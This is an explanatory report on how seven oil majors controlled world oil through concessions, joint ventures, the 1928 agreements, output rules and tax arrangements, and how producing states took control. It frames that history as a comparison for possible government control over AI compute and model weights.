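# Oil Companies, Resource Nationalism and the Prospect of State Control over AI Compute and Models

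## The companies, the governments and the terms of the comparison

From the 1920s to the early 1970s, seven American and European companies controlled most of the oil that moved between countries. They pumped, shipped, refined and sold it, largely under long contracts with governments in Latin America and the Middle East, and the American and British governments supported them. By 1980 the producing countries had taken control of most of that oil. Some governments bought the companies out over several years, and others took the wells by decree. An early attempt by Iran in 1951 failed.

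A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, most of them American, own the most capable AI models and much of the hardware that runs them, and governments have reasons to want some control over both. The history of state control over oil includes failures as well as successes, so it helps in judging what a government could do about AI and where the two industries differ.

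### The seven companies

Historians call the seven companies the majors, or the Seven Sisters. Each was integrated, meaning it owned the wells, tankers, refineries and filling stations needed to get oil from the desert to motorists. An independent was any oil company outside the seven, such as the American firm Occidental.

Three of the majors were fragments of Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's near-monopoly, which an American antitrust ruling broke up in 1911. Two more, Gulf and Texaco, grew out of the Spindletop field in Texas, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Seven Sisters redux* (2000) recounts. Royal Dutch/Shell combined a Dutch producer in the Far East with a British trading and shipping firm. The seventh, Anglo-Persian, began with a British venture in Iran. It was renamed Anglo-Iranian in 1935 and later British Petroleum.

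Mergers have since reduced the seven to four. Standard Oil of California bought Gulf in 1984 for $13.3 billion, took the name Chevron, and merged with Texaco in 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chevron is still going strong after 135 years* (2014). Exxon and Mobil merged at the end of the 1990s. The output shares in the table come from Madureira's *Squabbling Sisters* (2017), a study of how the companies priced Middle Eastern oil.

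| Company in 1947 | Where it was based | Share of world crude oil output, 1947 | Successor today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil of New Jersey (Exxon) | United States | 14.5% | ExxonMobil |
| Royal Dutch/Shell | Netherlands and Britain | 7.8% | Shell |
| Anglo-Iranian | Britain | 5.6% | BP |
| Texaco | United States | 5.2% | Chevron |
| Standard Oil of California | United States | 4.8% | Chevron |
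| Gulf | United States | 4.7% | Chevron |
| Socony (Mobil) | United States | 2.8% | ExxonMobil |

The shares add up to only about 45 percent of the world total, but that total includes the United States, where the home market absorbed most of a very large output and the majors had many competitors. For the western world outside the United States, *The international backdrop. The Seven Sisters and Opec* puts their share in the mid-1950s at almost 90 percent of both production and sales. Two decades later it had fallen to 61 percent of production and 56 percent of sales. The figures that exclude the United States matter more here because they describe the options of a producing country, which in 1955 had hardly anyone else to deal with if it wanted to sell its oil abroad.

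According to the FTC, the American competition authority, its 1952 staff report found that the seven companies controlled most refining, transport and marketing outside the United States, as well as wells, through layers of jointly owned subsidiaries. Agreements among the companies held the system together.

### Why oil mattered to governments, and why it paid so well

Navies gave governments their first strong reason to care about oil. In July 1913 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, described oil's advantages over coal to the House of Commons (Hansard, 1913). He said an oil-burning warship was faster than a similar coal-burning ship, could go at least 40 percent farther on the same weight of fuel, and needed fewer men at the furnaces. It could also refuel quickly without leaving its fighting position, whereas coaling exhausted the entire crew and left the ship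 unfit to fight for a time.

Oil was still a minor fuel. In a parliamentary question that August, also in Hansard (1913), an MP put petroleum at 4 percent of the world's combined output of coal and petroleum by weight, and Churchill accepted the figure. He did not expect the navy to run short, since it burned less than 200,000 tons a year out of a world output of nearly 50 million. He worried instead about the price, which had almost doubled in under two years. He conceded that most of the causes were natural but also saw a few rich combinations trying to control the trade. "The open market is becoming an open mockery," he told the House. His long-term answer was for the navy to own and produce its oil. In June 1914 the Commons approved £2.2 million for a controlling interest in Anglo-Persian, as Century Ireland's *British government buys Anglo-Persian Oil Company* describes.

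The United States had its own oil but feared running out. In 1919 it accounted for more than half of world oil consumption, and a 1908 government survey had forecast that American reserves would run out by 1935. The forecast was badly wrong, but it helped persuade Washington to urge American companies to seek oil abroad after the First World War, according to *Iran, Global Oil, and the United States, 1901–1947*. In 1941 British and Soviet armies invaded Iran, deposed its ruler and occupied the oil fields. By the late 1940s whole economies depended on oil for transport and industry. Oil was the largest single commodity under the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for postwar Europe, at 10 percent of all economic aid.

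Oil also yields large rents. Economists define rent as revenue above the costs of keeping an asset in production, where those costs include a normal profit. In 1947, for example, the four American majors that owned Aramco, the company that produced Saudi oil, agreed to buy its oil at $1.02 a barrel. Madureira shows that this price allowed for running costs, investment, dividends, and royalties and taxes to the Saudi government. By the end of the year, Aramco's official price for outside buyers was $2.22. The difference of $1.20 is only a rough measure of the rent, because the owners passed oil to their own affiliates at prices in between and because the $1.02 already included the Saudi government's share of the rent.

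The gap could be so wide partly because of geology. A buyer pays about the same for a barrel from a cheap well as for one from an expensive well, so the owner of the cheap well keeps the difference, and Middle Eastern wells were very cheap. Benninger, Devlin and colleagues (2024), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Cash Flow Analysis of Fiscal Regimes for Extractive Industries*, add that oil and mining projects are huge, cannot move and draw on deposits that run out, all of which creates room for rents that vary by deposit and over time. The other reason for the gap is that the companies' agreements kept prices from falling toward the cost of the cheapest oil. Rent is by definition revenue beyond what is needed to keep the wells running, so a company and a government can fight over it without stopping production.

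### Who owned the oil, and the two states behind every contract

In most countries the state owns oil in the ground. The United States is the main exception, because private landowners there can own the oil under their land and collect royalties on it. Elsewhere a company needs a concession, a long contract that gives it the exclusive right to find, produce and sell the oil in an area. In 1901 the shah of Iran granted one to William Knox D'Arcy, an English businessman, for £20,000 and 16 percent of net profits. D'Arcy's drillers struck oil in 1908, and Anglo-Persian took over the concession.

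This left the state in a strong legal position, since it kept sovereignty over the oil and could take back the companies' property by passing a law. In practice, the producing states held legal title for half a century without having control. *Iran, Global Oil, and the United States, 1901–1947* describes an Iranian government with little say in how Anglo-Persian operated, and oil companies in Mexico that twisted local law to suit themselves or ignored it.

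Every concession involved two states. The host state is where the asset lies. The home state is where the company is based, and it supports the company through its law and diplomacy. For Anglo-Persian, Iran was the host state and Britain the home state.

Britain bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company's shares in 1914, which gave it a potential say over the company wherever it operated. When Iran nationalized the company's operations in 1951, it gained control only of what was on Iranian soil, not of the company's tankers or foreign customers. Host states carried out the takeovers of the 1970s, while most current proposals for state control of AI concern home states, so an argument that doesn't distinguish between the two can go wrong without anyone noticing.

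### From a higher tax to a seizure

Resource nationalism, the broadest term for what host states did, covers any effort by a host state to gain more revenue from its natural resources, or more control over them, through taxes, rules or ownership. Participation, nationalization and expropriation are narrower terms, and people often use the last two interchangeably. A hypothetical oil field helps to distinguish them.

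Suppose a foreign company holds the concession for a field that produces 100,000 barrels a day. Each barrel sells for $2.00 and costs $0.50 to produce, including a normal profit. The rent is therefore $1.50 a barrel, or $150,000 a day. The host state receives $30,000 of this and the company keeps $120,000.

The government first raises its income to $75,000 a day with a tax and requires the company to train local engineers. These measures are resource nationalism, even though the company still owns everything it owned before. A few years later the government negotiates the purchase of 40 percent of the concession. Buying a share through negotiation is called participation, and the share often grows over time. The state now collects 40 percent of the company's $75,000 on top of the tax, so its income rises to $105,000 a day, less whatever it still owes for the purchase. Its representatives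 can also read the accounts and vote on how much to produce.

Then a new government takes the company's remaining 60 percent by decree. This is expropriation, the compulsory taking of property from its owner. If the government gives the shares to a national oil company (an oil company that a state owns), the decree is also a nationalization, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership. Both terms apply whether or not the government pays compensation. The state now receives the full $150,000 a day, as long as it can keep the wells running and find buyers.

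Expropriation and nationalization can occur separately. The government would have expropriated the company without nationalizing the field if it had handed the 60 percent to a local businessman. If the company had agreed to sell, the field would have become state property without any expropriation.

Real governments often stopped early on this path or waited years between steps. Mexico's 1917 constitution declared the nation's dominion over its oil inalienable, but Mexico did not nationalize the industry until 1938. In the meantime the companies, whose big Mexican fields were also deteriorating, turned to Venezuela. Output there rose from 900 barrels a day in 1918 to 289,000 in 1928.

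### Dates, 1901 to 1980

- 1901: D'Arcy concession in Iran
- 1908: oil discovery in Iran
- 1911: breakup of Standard Oil
- 1914: British government purchase of a majority of Anglo-Persian
- 1917: Mexican constitution
- 1928: Red Line and Achnacarry agreements among the companies
- 1938: Mexican nationalization
- 1941: British and Soviet invasion of Iran
- 1950: equal division of profits in Saudi Arabia
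- 1951: Iranian nationalization
- 1953: coup in Iran
- 1954: return of the foreign companies to Iran, as a consortium
- 1960: foundation of OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries
- 1969: coup in Libya
- 1972: Iraqi nationalization
- 1973: Arab oil embargo
- 1976: Venezuelan nationalization
- 1979: Iranian revolution
- 1980: completion of Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco

### The assets in question today

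The comparison covers two kinds of AI asset, compute and models. Compute means the chips that companies use to train and run AI models, and the data centers that house, power and cool those chips. Like a refinery, a data center stands on some state's territory, and its owner cannot quickly move it.

Model weights are the numbers a trained AI model has learned, stored in a file. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly as the model processes very large amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. They can also copy the file while the first owner keeps the original, whereas taking a barrel of oil deprives its owner of it.

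State control is a state's power to decide how others may use an asset, whether or not the state owns it. A government that owns no shares in a data center but decides who may rent its chips has a good deal of state control. The term is clearer than "state capture" for a government's takeover of such assets, because "state capture" usually means that someone has captured the state. *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies*, an early article on the subject, applies the phrase to firms that illicitly shape a state's laws and policies to their own advantage. Saunders and Malone (2025), in *State Capture*, also count officials, family dynasties and foreign governments as possible captors, but they too define it as the capture of a state's institutions.

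A host state or a home state could take control of AI assets from the owner of a data center or the developer of a model, which are sometimes the same company. The means range from taxes and rules to share purchases to outright seizure. A state could also copy model weights.

| | Host state | Home state |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Iran nationalizes Anglo-Iranian's fields and refinery in 1951 | Britain buys a majority of Anglo-Persian's shares in 1914 |
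| AI (hypothetical) | A government seizes a data center that a foreign company built on its territory | A government orders a developer based in its country to hand over a model's weights |

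## How seven companies controlled the supply of oil

From the late 1920s on, the big oil companies worried more about selling oil than about finding it. In early 1944, experts the American government had sent to the Middle East reported that any one of the four groups of companies there could meet all the demand for the region's oil for many years. They expected capacity to reach as much as four times the likely market (quoted in US Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*, 1975). With so much oil expected, a company could keep its price up only if it and its competitors all left some oil in the ground.

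### Concessions

A concession kept competitors off the fields. D'Arcy's had a sixty-year term and covered all of Iran except five northern provinces along the Russian border. According to Malek's *Oil in Iran between the Two World Wars*, it also gave him the sole right to transport oil within that area, so a second company could not have lawfully piped oil to the coast.

Standard Oil of California (Socal) got an exclusive sixty-year concession in Saudi Arabia in 1933. After the first exports in 1939, the king enlarged the concession to 444,000 square miles, roughly half of his kingdom.

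Contracts like these left a government dealing with one producer for two generations. The producer decided how fast to drill and could hold land just to keep others out. When Socal arrived in Arabia, the companies that shared Iraq's oil set up Petroleum Concessions Ltd. to acquire concessions around the Middle East and keep Socal from expanding (Fitzgerald, 1991, *Compagnie Française des Pétroles and the Defense of the Red Line Regime*).

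### Shared ownership

Several majors usually shared ownership of each big Middle Eastern concession. The table uses the companies' later, more familiar names. CFP is the Compagnie Française des Pétroles, which the French government helped to create in 1924. Calouste Gulbenkian was an Armenian businessman whose stake in Iraq dated from before the First World War.

| Owner | Iraq Petroleum Company, from 1934 | Aramco (Saudi Arabia), after the 1947 deal | Kuwait | Iranian consortium, from 1955 |
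|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 23.75% | – | 50% | 40% |
| Shell | 23.75% | – | – | 14% |
| Exxon | 11.875% | 30% | – | 7% |
| Mobil | 11.875% | 10% | – | 7% |
| Socal | – | 30% | – | 7% |
| Texaco | – | 30% | – | 7% |
| Gulf | – | – | 50% | 7% |
| CFP | 23.75% | – | – | 6% |
| Others | 5% (Gulbenkian) | – | – | 5% (American independents) |

Each of the seven majors had a share in at least two of these ventures, and BP, Exxon and Mobil had shares in three. Partners in a field pay jointly for its wells and pipelines, so they have to agree in advance on how much oil each will want. A company that hoped to sell far more oil in Germany or Japan therefore had to reveal its plans to the firms whose customers it wanted to win.

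Joint ownership also reduced the advantage a company could gain over its rivals by developing more oil. In June 1946 Ronald Stoner, a Socal director, wrote in a memorandum that Exxon shared all of its overseas production with Shell, so whenever Exxon developed more oil in Venezuela, Iraq or Indonesia, Shell got more too. The majors did make agreements with each other, but Madureira cites several historians who think they had little need for secret ones, because companies that owned so much together came to share assumptions about prices and growth.

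### The two agreements of 1928

The owners of the Iraq Petroleum Company signed the Red Line Agreement on July 31, 1928. This binding contract covered the lands of the former Ottoman Empire, outlined in red on an attached map. The area included Iraq, Turkey, Syria and most of Arabia, but not Iran. Inside the line, the partners could look for and produce oil only through the joint company. A partner that acquired a concession of its own had to offer the others a share.

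The partners mostly kept to these terms for almost twenty years, but the terms didn't bind outsiders. Socal acquired a concession in Bahrain in 1928, struck oil there in 1932 and moved on to Saudi Arabia the next year. Exxon, Mobil and Shell tried to buy it out from 1934 to 1936. Their own contract made a deal harder because it entitled CFP to 23.75 percent of whatever they bought. CFP agreed in 1935 to give up that claim in exchange for cheaper Iraqi oil, but the talks with Socal failed anyway.

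Exxon and Mobil broke the agreement in 1946, when they wanted to buy into Aramco. English lawyers had advised them that the agreement had lapsed during the war, because CFP and Gulbenkian were in occupied France and so were legally enemies. CFP threatened to sue and demanded a share of Aramco. Exxon and Mobil eventually settled with CFP over Iraqi oil and kept it out of Saudi Arabia.

The other agreement of 1928 dealt with markets. That September, the heads of Exxon, Shell and BP met at Achnacarry Castle in Scotland. *Iran, Global Oil, and the United States, 1901–1947* quotes their declaration that "excessive competition has resulted in the tremendous overproduction of today." They agreed to leave their shares of each market "as is", so a company could grow only as fast as the market did. Companies with spare oil or refineries would exchange with each other rather than build more. Other majors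 joined the system, which applied outside the United States and came to cover 85 percent of crude output and 90 percent of product sales there, by Fitzgerald's figures.

A pricing formula called Gulf-plus supported the arrangement by preventing sellers from offering lower prices to nearby customers. A buyer anywhere in the world paid the price of oil in Texas plus the cost of shipping it from the Gulf of Mexico, wherever the oil had come from. A buyer in Bombay, for example, would pay for a voyage from Texas even if the tanker had come from Iran, and the seller would keep the difference.

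The companies seem to have taken the Achnacarry rules seriously in the 1930s. During the 1935 talks about Socal, CFP's managers understood that the majors would have to cut production elsewhere if they brought the fields in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia into use. The war then weakened the rules. Submarines forced tankers onto new routes, governments supervised the trade, and some sellers in the Middle East offered discounts. Madureira finds that buyers and sellers in the Persian Gulf were negotiating prices case by case by 1945.

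In January 1953, however, the Department of Justice's *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel* argued that the basic agreements had continued without interruption since 1928. *States, Firms, and Oil* (Kanwar 2000), a thesis based on the archives of BP and Shell, gives this some support. It shows that the Allies ran their wartime oil supply through industry committees, which continued the companies' cooperation of the 1930s, and this cooperation evidently survived the war better than their price formula did.

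### Tankers, refineries and buyers

Crude oil has few uses until it is refined. The majors controlled refining and transport, so most crude passed between branches of the same company without reaching an open market. A newcomer had to sell its oil to a competitor or build its own sales network.

Socal had oil in Bahrain but no wholesale network east of Suez, and Exxon's managers expected Socal to break into the Asian market by cutting prices. Texaco had 10 percent of that market but was short of oil outside the United States. In 1936 Socal gave Texaco a half-share of its producing companies in Bahrain and Saudi Arabia in return for half of Texaco's distribution system east of Suez. CFP had even less room for extra oil. Its president told the executive committee in 1935 that additional crude would be "disastrous" because the company had neither the refineries to process it nor the customers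 to take it.

Ten years later Socal and Texaco had to decide whether to let Exxon into Aramco. According to the Senate subcommittee, a Socal study estimated that Aramco could sell 9.2 billion barrels over the remaining life of the concession through its existing owners, and 18.8 billion if Exxon joined. The owners agreed to sell 30 percent to Exxon and 10 percent to Mobil.

Stoner had argued against the deal. Saudi oil cost 33 cents a barrel to produce, and Aramco's owners could sell it for as little as 90 cents while the older majors charged $1.30 or more. He wrote that with enough tankers Socal could ship its oil anywhere in the world, and he thought American independents short of crude would buy it and might pay in advance. He had a point, since Socal and Texaco tripled their joint market share by 1947. Lacking a sales network was a serious handicap, but a company with very cheap oil and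 enough capital could overcome it.

Exxon wanted a share of Aramco partly because it saw the same possibility. In a strategy paper from March 1946, the company said it hoped a deal would ease the pressure from Socal and Texaco as they expanded. Until then, Aramco's owners had taken its oil at cost and kept all the profit from selling it. Exxon proposed that Aramco charge its owners more and divide the profit among them according to their shares.

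The change would make price-cutting much less attractive. Suppose a barrel costs 33 cents to produce and Aramco charges its owners $1.00, a profit of 67 cents. Socal and Texaco together own 60 percent of Aramco, so they get back 40 cents. Each barrel then effectively costs them 60 cents instead of 33. The other 27 cents of profit goes to Exxon and Mobil, whose customers they might hope to win. A Mobil executive wrote that the plan would lead to "the stabilization of the world price of oil".

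Long-term contracts between the companies committed more of the region's oil. Exxon and Mobil each agreed to buy large volumes from BP for twenty years, and the contracts restricted where they could ship the oil. Shell secured 275,000 barrels a day from Gulf, which had more Kuwaiti oil than it could sell. Because companies with surplus oil supplied those that were short, few large buyers remained for other sellers.

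Howard Page, who had coordinated Exxon's business in the Middle East, later told the Senate subcommittee that the American independents could not have sold much Iranian oil because they had no outlets abroad. But this view suited Exxon, and when the Iranian consortium set aside 5 percent for independents, eleven of them asked for a total of 36 percent. Page said they had inflated their requests because they knew they would have to divide a small share. Even so, a government that took over its own oil field would have been in a weaker position than Socal in 1932, because it had no refineries or customers abroad and the majors might refuse to deal with it.

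### How the Iranian consortium set its output

The majors had to plan production across countries together. If they produced more in Iran than they could sell, they had to hold back in Saudi Arabia or Kuwait, where the government also depended on oil revenue. According to a State Department paper, the members of the Iranian consortium refused in the late 1960s to guarantee Iran any rate of growth because they expected other producing countries to demand the same. The CIA's *The Iranian Oil Dispute* reported that the companies believed the shah's demands would give Iran a "heavily disproportionate share" of the yearly increase in Persian Gulf output.

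The consortium called its planned yearly output the Aggregate Programmed Quantity, or APQ. It set the APQ as follows:

1. Each member nominated a figure for the consortium's total output in the coming year.
2. The consortium ranked the nominations from highest to lowest.
3. Starting from the top, it added up the shareholdings of the members.
4. The nomination at which the running total reached 70 percent became the APQ.
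5. Each member could then take its own percentage of the APQ.

The shareholdings in this example are real, but the nominations are invented.

| Member | Nomination (million barrels a day) | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFP | 2.3 | 6% | 6% |
| Independents | 2.2 | 5% | 11% |
| BP | 2.1 | 40% | 51% |
| Shell | 2.0 | 14% | 65% |
| Mobil | **1.9** | 7% | **72%** |
| Gulf | 1.8 | 7% | 79% |
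| Exxon | 1.7 | 7% | 86% |
| Socal | 1.6 | 7% | 93% |
| Texaco | 1.6 | 7% | 100% |

The running total passes 70 percent at Mobil, so the APQ is 1.9 million barrels a day. CFP wanted 6 percent of 2.3 million, or 138,000 barrels a day, but can take only 114,000. Exxon can take 133,000, which is more than the 119,000 its own nomination implied. If a simple majority had been enough, BP's figure would have set the APQ and Iran would have produced another 200,000 barrels a day.

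Under this rule, any group of members with more than 30 percent of the shares could hold output down, and BP could do so alone. The four owners of Aramco had good reason to favor Saudi Arabia, but they held only 28 percent of the consortium and needed one more member to join them. Iran had no nomination, and the companies kept the rule secret.

The consortium had separate rules for "over-lifting", which meant taking more than a member's share of the APQ. According to a State Department record, Eugene Rostow, a senior American diplomat, asked the companies in the late 1960s whether they could raise the APQ or change these rules so that members short of crude could take more. His question implies that members were not free to buy as much Iranian oil as they could sell.

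### Cartel, quasi cartel or oligopoly

In 1943 British and American companies, nearly all of them majors or their subsidiaries, produced about 95 percent of the Middle East's oil and held 93 percent of its refining capacity. Three years later Mobil's chief lawyer warned his colleagues that the Aramco deal would give seven companies "practical control" of the Eastern Hemisphere's crude reserves. He thought this control might break American antitrust law even if the companies never used it.

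The majors' share of production slipped somewhat from almost 90 percent in the mid-1950s. In *The Seven Sisters*, Sampson cites the economist Edith Penrose's figures of 72 percent in 1960 and 76 percent in 1966 for the area outside North America and the Communist countries. The mid-1950s estimate covers a slightly different area, so the size of the drop may not be exact. The share rose from 1960 to 1966 even though independents were expanding abroad and prices were falling.

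Companies with a high market share form a cartel only if they agree to fix prices or limit output. An oligopoly has so few sellers that each can watch the others and avoid starting a price war without any agreement. American law treats cartels as a crime, which is why the companies resisted the word. The Press' *World Oil* (1953) reported that they all denied acting illegally. The Spectator's *Oil Accused* was unimpressed by the FTC's 1952 report and found no very sinister plot in it. The Justice Department's case against the companies ended in 1968 without a trial, so no court decided whether they had formed a cartel.

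Historians and economists also disagree. *Iran, Global Oil, and the United States, 1901–1947* describes even the Achnacarry agreement as the plan for an oligopoly, because the companies intended to keep competing within limits. The economist Wayne Leeman called the majors a "natural oligopoly", since only a few companies could afford to find, ship and refine oil at the scale required. Francisco Parra preferred "quasi cartel". Madureira, who compares these views, explains that Parra meant the written and secret agreements that limited output in Saudi Arabia and Iran.

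"Cartel" seems the right word for the 1930s, because the companies had agreed on market shares and a common way of pricing, even if they still competed to some extent. For the 1950s and 1960s, Parra's term fits better. Scale can explain why there were so few companies, but not why a rule let 31 percent of the shareholders overrule the other 69 percent. Still, there is no good evidence of a single worldwide quota after the war, and the majors' interests sometimes differed. Exxon, Mobil, Shell and BP had the most to lose from lower prices, while Socal, Texaco and Gulf had cheap Middle Eastern oil and fewer established markets to protect.

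Sampson thought the companies cared less about overcharging motorists than about standing together against the producing countries. The two aims were compatible, because a rule that restrained output let the companies tell each government that they had to consider the other producing countries, and it could also support the price.

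## How companies and governments divided the revenue

The companies controlled how much oil a country produced, while its contract and tax laws determined how much its government earned on each barrel. Early contracts promised a fixed royalty or a share of profits. By the late 1950s the big exporting countries were taking half of the profit, which they calculated from a price the companies published.

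If a barrel of Persian Gulf oil costs $0.20 to produce and sells for $1.80, the company and the government have $1.60 to divide. These illustrative figures are not far from the real ones around 1960. Aramco's production cost fell from 33 cents in 1947 to 13 cents in 1973, according to *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*.

### Royalties and the first profit shares

A royalty is a payment to the owner of a resource for each unit that a company extracts. Many early concessions set the royalty at a fixed amount per ton, regardless of the oil's price. Aramco owed Saudi Arabia a royalty set in gold, which was worth about 32 cents a barrel in 1950, according to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Funkhouser, 1951), a State Department record of a talk with the company.

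A government can easily check a fixed royalty, because it only has to count the tons that leave the port. It gets paid even when the company makes no profit, but it gains nothing from a higher price. With a royalty of $0.30 on the illustrative barrel, the company keeps $1.30. If the price rises to $2.00, the company keeps $1.50 and the government still gets $0.30. The government can earn more only if the company produces more, and the majors were trying to hold production down.

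Iran's 1901 contract gave it 16 percent of annual net profits, so the payment depended on what counted as profit. By the 1920s Anglo-Persian had subsidiaries that owned tankers and foreign refineries, and Iran wanted a share of their profits too. The two sides reached an agreement on the calculation in 1920, but Iran's parliament never ratified it, Shafiee notes in *Machineries of Oil*, a history of the company in Iran. The payment fell from £1.4 million for 1927 to about £502,000 for 1928, even though production rose by 11 percent, and Iran could not check the accounts. When the payment dropped to about £300,000 during the Depression, the shah's government canceled the 1901 contract.

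A new contract in 1933 gave Iran 4 shillings a ton, plus 20 percent of any dividends to ordinary shareholders above £671,250, with a guaranteed minimum of £750,000 a year. The tonnage payment alone would come to £1.2 million on 6 million tons, the yearly output Iran had been demanding. Dividends were easier to verify than profits, but the company's directors still decided how much profit to pay out as dividends. Iran was also entitled to 20 percent of any growth in the company's general reserve, but it could collect this only when the concession ended.

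### The equal split

Venezuela moved to an equal division of profits in the 1940s. Exxon knew the arrangement because it owned Creole, the largest producer there, and it also owned 30 percent of Aramco. Time's *The King Comes West* says that the Saudi agreement of 1950 was patterned on Creole's, and that Aramco offered it after seeing Britain's growing troubles in Iran.

King Ibn Saud issued two tax decrees in late 1950. One imposed a general income tax, which took 20 percent of company profits, and the other a 50 percent tax on oil companies. Aramco accepted both on December 30. The rates did not add up to 70 percent, because the second tax only brought the kingdom's total income from Aramco up to half of the profit. Terry Duce of Aramco gave the State Department these figures for 1950 in confidence:

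| Aramco in 1950 | Million dollars |
|---|---|
| Income before expenses | 292 |
| Expenses | 66 |
| American taxes | 6 |
| **Profit to divide** | **220** |
| Saudi royalties and rents | 58 |
| Saudi duties | 8 |
| Saudi 20 percent tax | 32 |
| Saudi 50 percent tax | 12 |
| **Saudi total** | **110** |
| **Left for Aramco** | **110** |

The two new taxes raised the Saudi government's income from $66 million to $110 million, according to Duce. Time's *Half & Half* reported a smaller increase, from $60 million to $90 million, on a profit of $180 million. Duce's numbers seem more reliable because they came from the company and include a breakdown. Time's *Six Kingdoms of Oil* reported that the kingdom received $125 million in 1951.

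Aramco's American tax was only $6 million, and Duce said the new Saudi laws "virtually eliminated" it. He did not explain the $6 million figure, which makes sense only given an American tax rule that let the company pay Saudi Arabia far more without losing much itself.

### The foreign tax credit

Since 1918, the foreign tax credit has let American companies subtract income tax they pay abroad from the American tax they owe on the same income. GAO's *The Foreign Tax Credit and U.S. Energy Policy* (1980) explains that the credit was meant to keep two governments from both taxing the same profit in full. A royalty is an ordinary business cost, so a company can deduct it only from its taxable profit. At an American tax rate of 50 percent, a dollar of royalty saves the company 50 cents of American tax, while a dollar of foreign income tax saves it a dollar.

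The table applies that illustrative rate to the same barrel. The host government starts with a royalty of $0.30 and wants another $0.50.

| Who receives the $1.60 | Royalty of $0.30 | Royalty of $0.80 | Royalty of $0.30 and income tax of $0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host government | $0.30 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| US Treasury | $0.65 | $0.40 | $0.15 |
| Company | $0.65 | $0.40 | $0.65 |

If the government collects another $0.50 by raising the royalty, the company and the US Treasury each lose $0.25. If it collects the $0.50 as an income tax instead, the Treasury loses all of it and the company loses nothing.

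This also explains why the Saudi deal cut the royalty from 32 cents a barrel to about 21. Saudi Arabia did not lose money, because the 50 percent tax still brought its total up to half of the profit. More of that total now counted as income tax, so Aramco could claim a larger credit.

American taxpayers bore most of the cost. In *Proposed Treasury Action on Auditing Aramco Tax Statements*, Byroade (1953), the State Department official in charge of the region, estimated that the US Treasury was losing about $200 million a year to the Middle Eastern governments. Other companies had worked hard to qualify. Gulf reorganized its whole business in Kuwait, and Exxon and Mobil negotiated at length with their British and French partners in Iraq. The Iraq Petroleum Company supplied its owners at cost, so it probably had little profit for Iraq to tax.

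Historians and officials have disagreed over whether Washington planned this as hidden foreign aid. Blum (2024), who worked on the Senate's inquiry into the oil companies, presents it in *The petroleum cartel* as a way to support the Saudi government without asking Congress for an aid bill. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, attributes a similar view to "some" and says the Saudis followed the US Treasury's advice in imposing their income tax.

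Documents from the time suggest the process was less orderly. Eleven days after the agreement, State Department officials were still asking Aramco how the Saudi taxes worked. Duce told them the company would probably just file its tax returns and "await developments". In 1953 the Treasury was auditing Aramco's 1950 return and did not want to take sole responsibility for approving the credit. Byroade preferred to settle the matter without Congress. He warned that if the Treasury refused, Middle Eastern governments could make the companies incorporate locally, and the United States might not recover the money anyway. By then the State Department knew roughly what the arrangement cost and wanted to leave it alone, whoever had designed it.

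The credit could not exceed the American tax due on foreign income, so a host government that taxed profits more heavily than the United States did would eventually be taking money from the company itself. This may be one reason the companies found an equal split easier to accept than a larger government share. *Profit Sharing Between Governments and Multinationals in Natural Resource Extraction* (McMillan and Waxman, 2007) describes how Venezuela damaged its good relations with the United States in 1958 by setting its oil tax rate ten percentage points above the American rate.

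The credit remained controversial. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney complained that Aramco had paid no American corporate income tax the previous year, as Time's *The Case of Aramco* reported. By 1976 five oil companies were claiming $14.8 billion in credits, 86 percent of the industry's total. In *Oil and Gas Tax Subsidies*, the advocacy group FACT Coalition is still urging Congress to limit oil companies' credits to what they would owe abroad under a general income tax.

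### The posted price

To tax half of a company's profit, a government has to know the price of the company's oil. Most oil passed between branches of the same company, which could choose the price. By selling crude cheaply to its own refinery abroad, a company could move the profit to where the host state could not tax it.

One way around this was the posted price, the price at which a company publicly offered to sell its crude. Madureira notes that posted prices later served mainly as a basis for tax. In the 1960s the posted price in the Persian Gulf stayed at about $1.80, while real prices were between $1.30 and $1.50.

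On the illustrative barrel, the government taxes the posted price minus the cost, a profit of $1.60, and receives $0.80. If the company actually sells the barrel for $1.50, it still owes $0.80 and keeps $0.50 after paying its $0.20 of costs. The company therefore bears the whole discount, and the government receives 62 percent of the actual profit under an agreement to share profits equally.

The government's share also depended on how royalties were treated. At first, companies counted the royalty toward the government's half of the profit. A royalty of 12.5 percent on a posted price of $1.80 is $0.225, so the government collected that amount plus $0.575 in tax, for the same total of $0.80. In the 1960s the producing countries tried to have the royalty treated as a cost. The company would then pay the $0.225 and deduct it, leaving a taxable profit of $1.375. Half of that is about $0.69,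 which brings the government's total to about $0.91. The government gains about $0.11, half of the royalty, with no change in the tax rate.

| Posted price | Real price | Treatment of royalty | Government receives | Company keeps, before American tax | Government's share of real profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.80 | $1.80 | Part of the half | $0.80 | $0.80 | 50% |
| $1.80 | $1.50 | Part of the half | $0.80 | $0.50 | 62% |
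| $1.70 | $1.50 | Part of the half | $0.75 | $0.55 | 58% |
| $1.80 | $1.50 | Cost | $0.91 | $0.39 | 70% |

The third row shows a $0.10 cut in the posted price. The customer still pays the same real price, but the government loses $0.05 and the company gains $0.05.

### The price cuts of 1959 and 1960

In the late 1950s oil was plentiful and companies were offering larger discounts, but they still owed tax on the full posted price. In February 1959 they cut posted prices in the Persian Gulf by 18 cents a barrel. Exxon cut its prices by up to another 14 cents in August 1960, and the other majors followed, some with smaller cuts.

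The first cut cost a producing government 9 cents a barrel, and the second up to 7 cents. At the full 16 cents, a country that exported a million barrels a day lost about $58 million a year. The companies could fairly say that they had been paying tax on money they never received. But they had also reduced the income of several governments without their consent, and in September 1960 five of those governments founded OPEC.

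### Formulas and politics

Shafiee argues that oil companies relied on formulas partly to keep disputes with governments under control. If a government asked who should control its oil and how much to produce, Anglo-Persian could answer with ratios and definitions. This could turn a dispute about sovereignty into one about accounting, where the company's own staff had the data and expertise.

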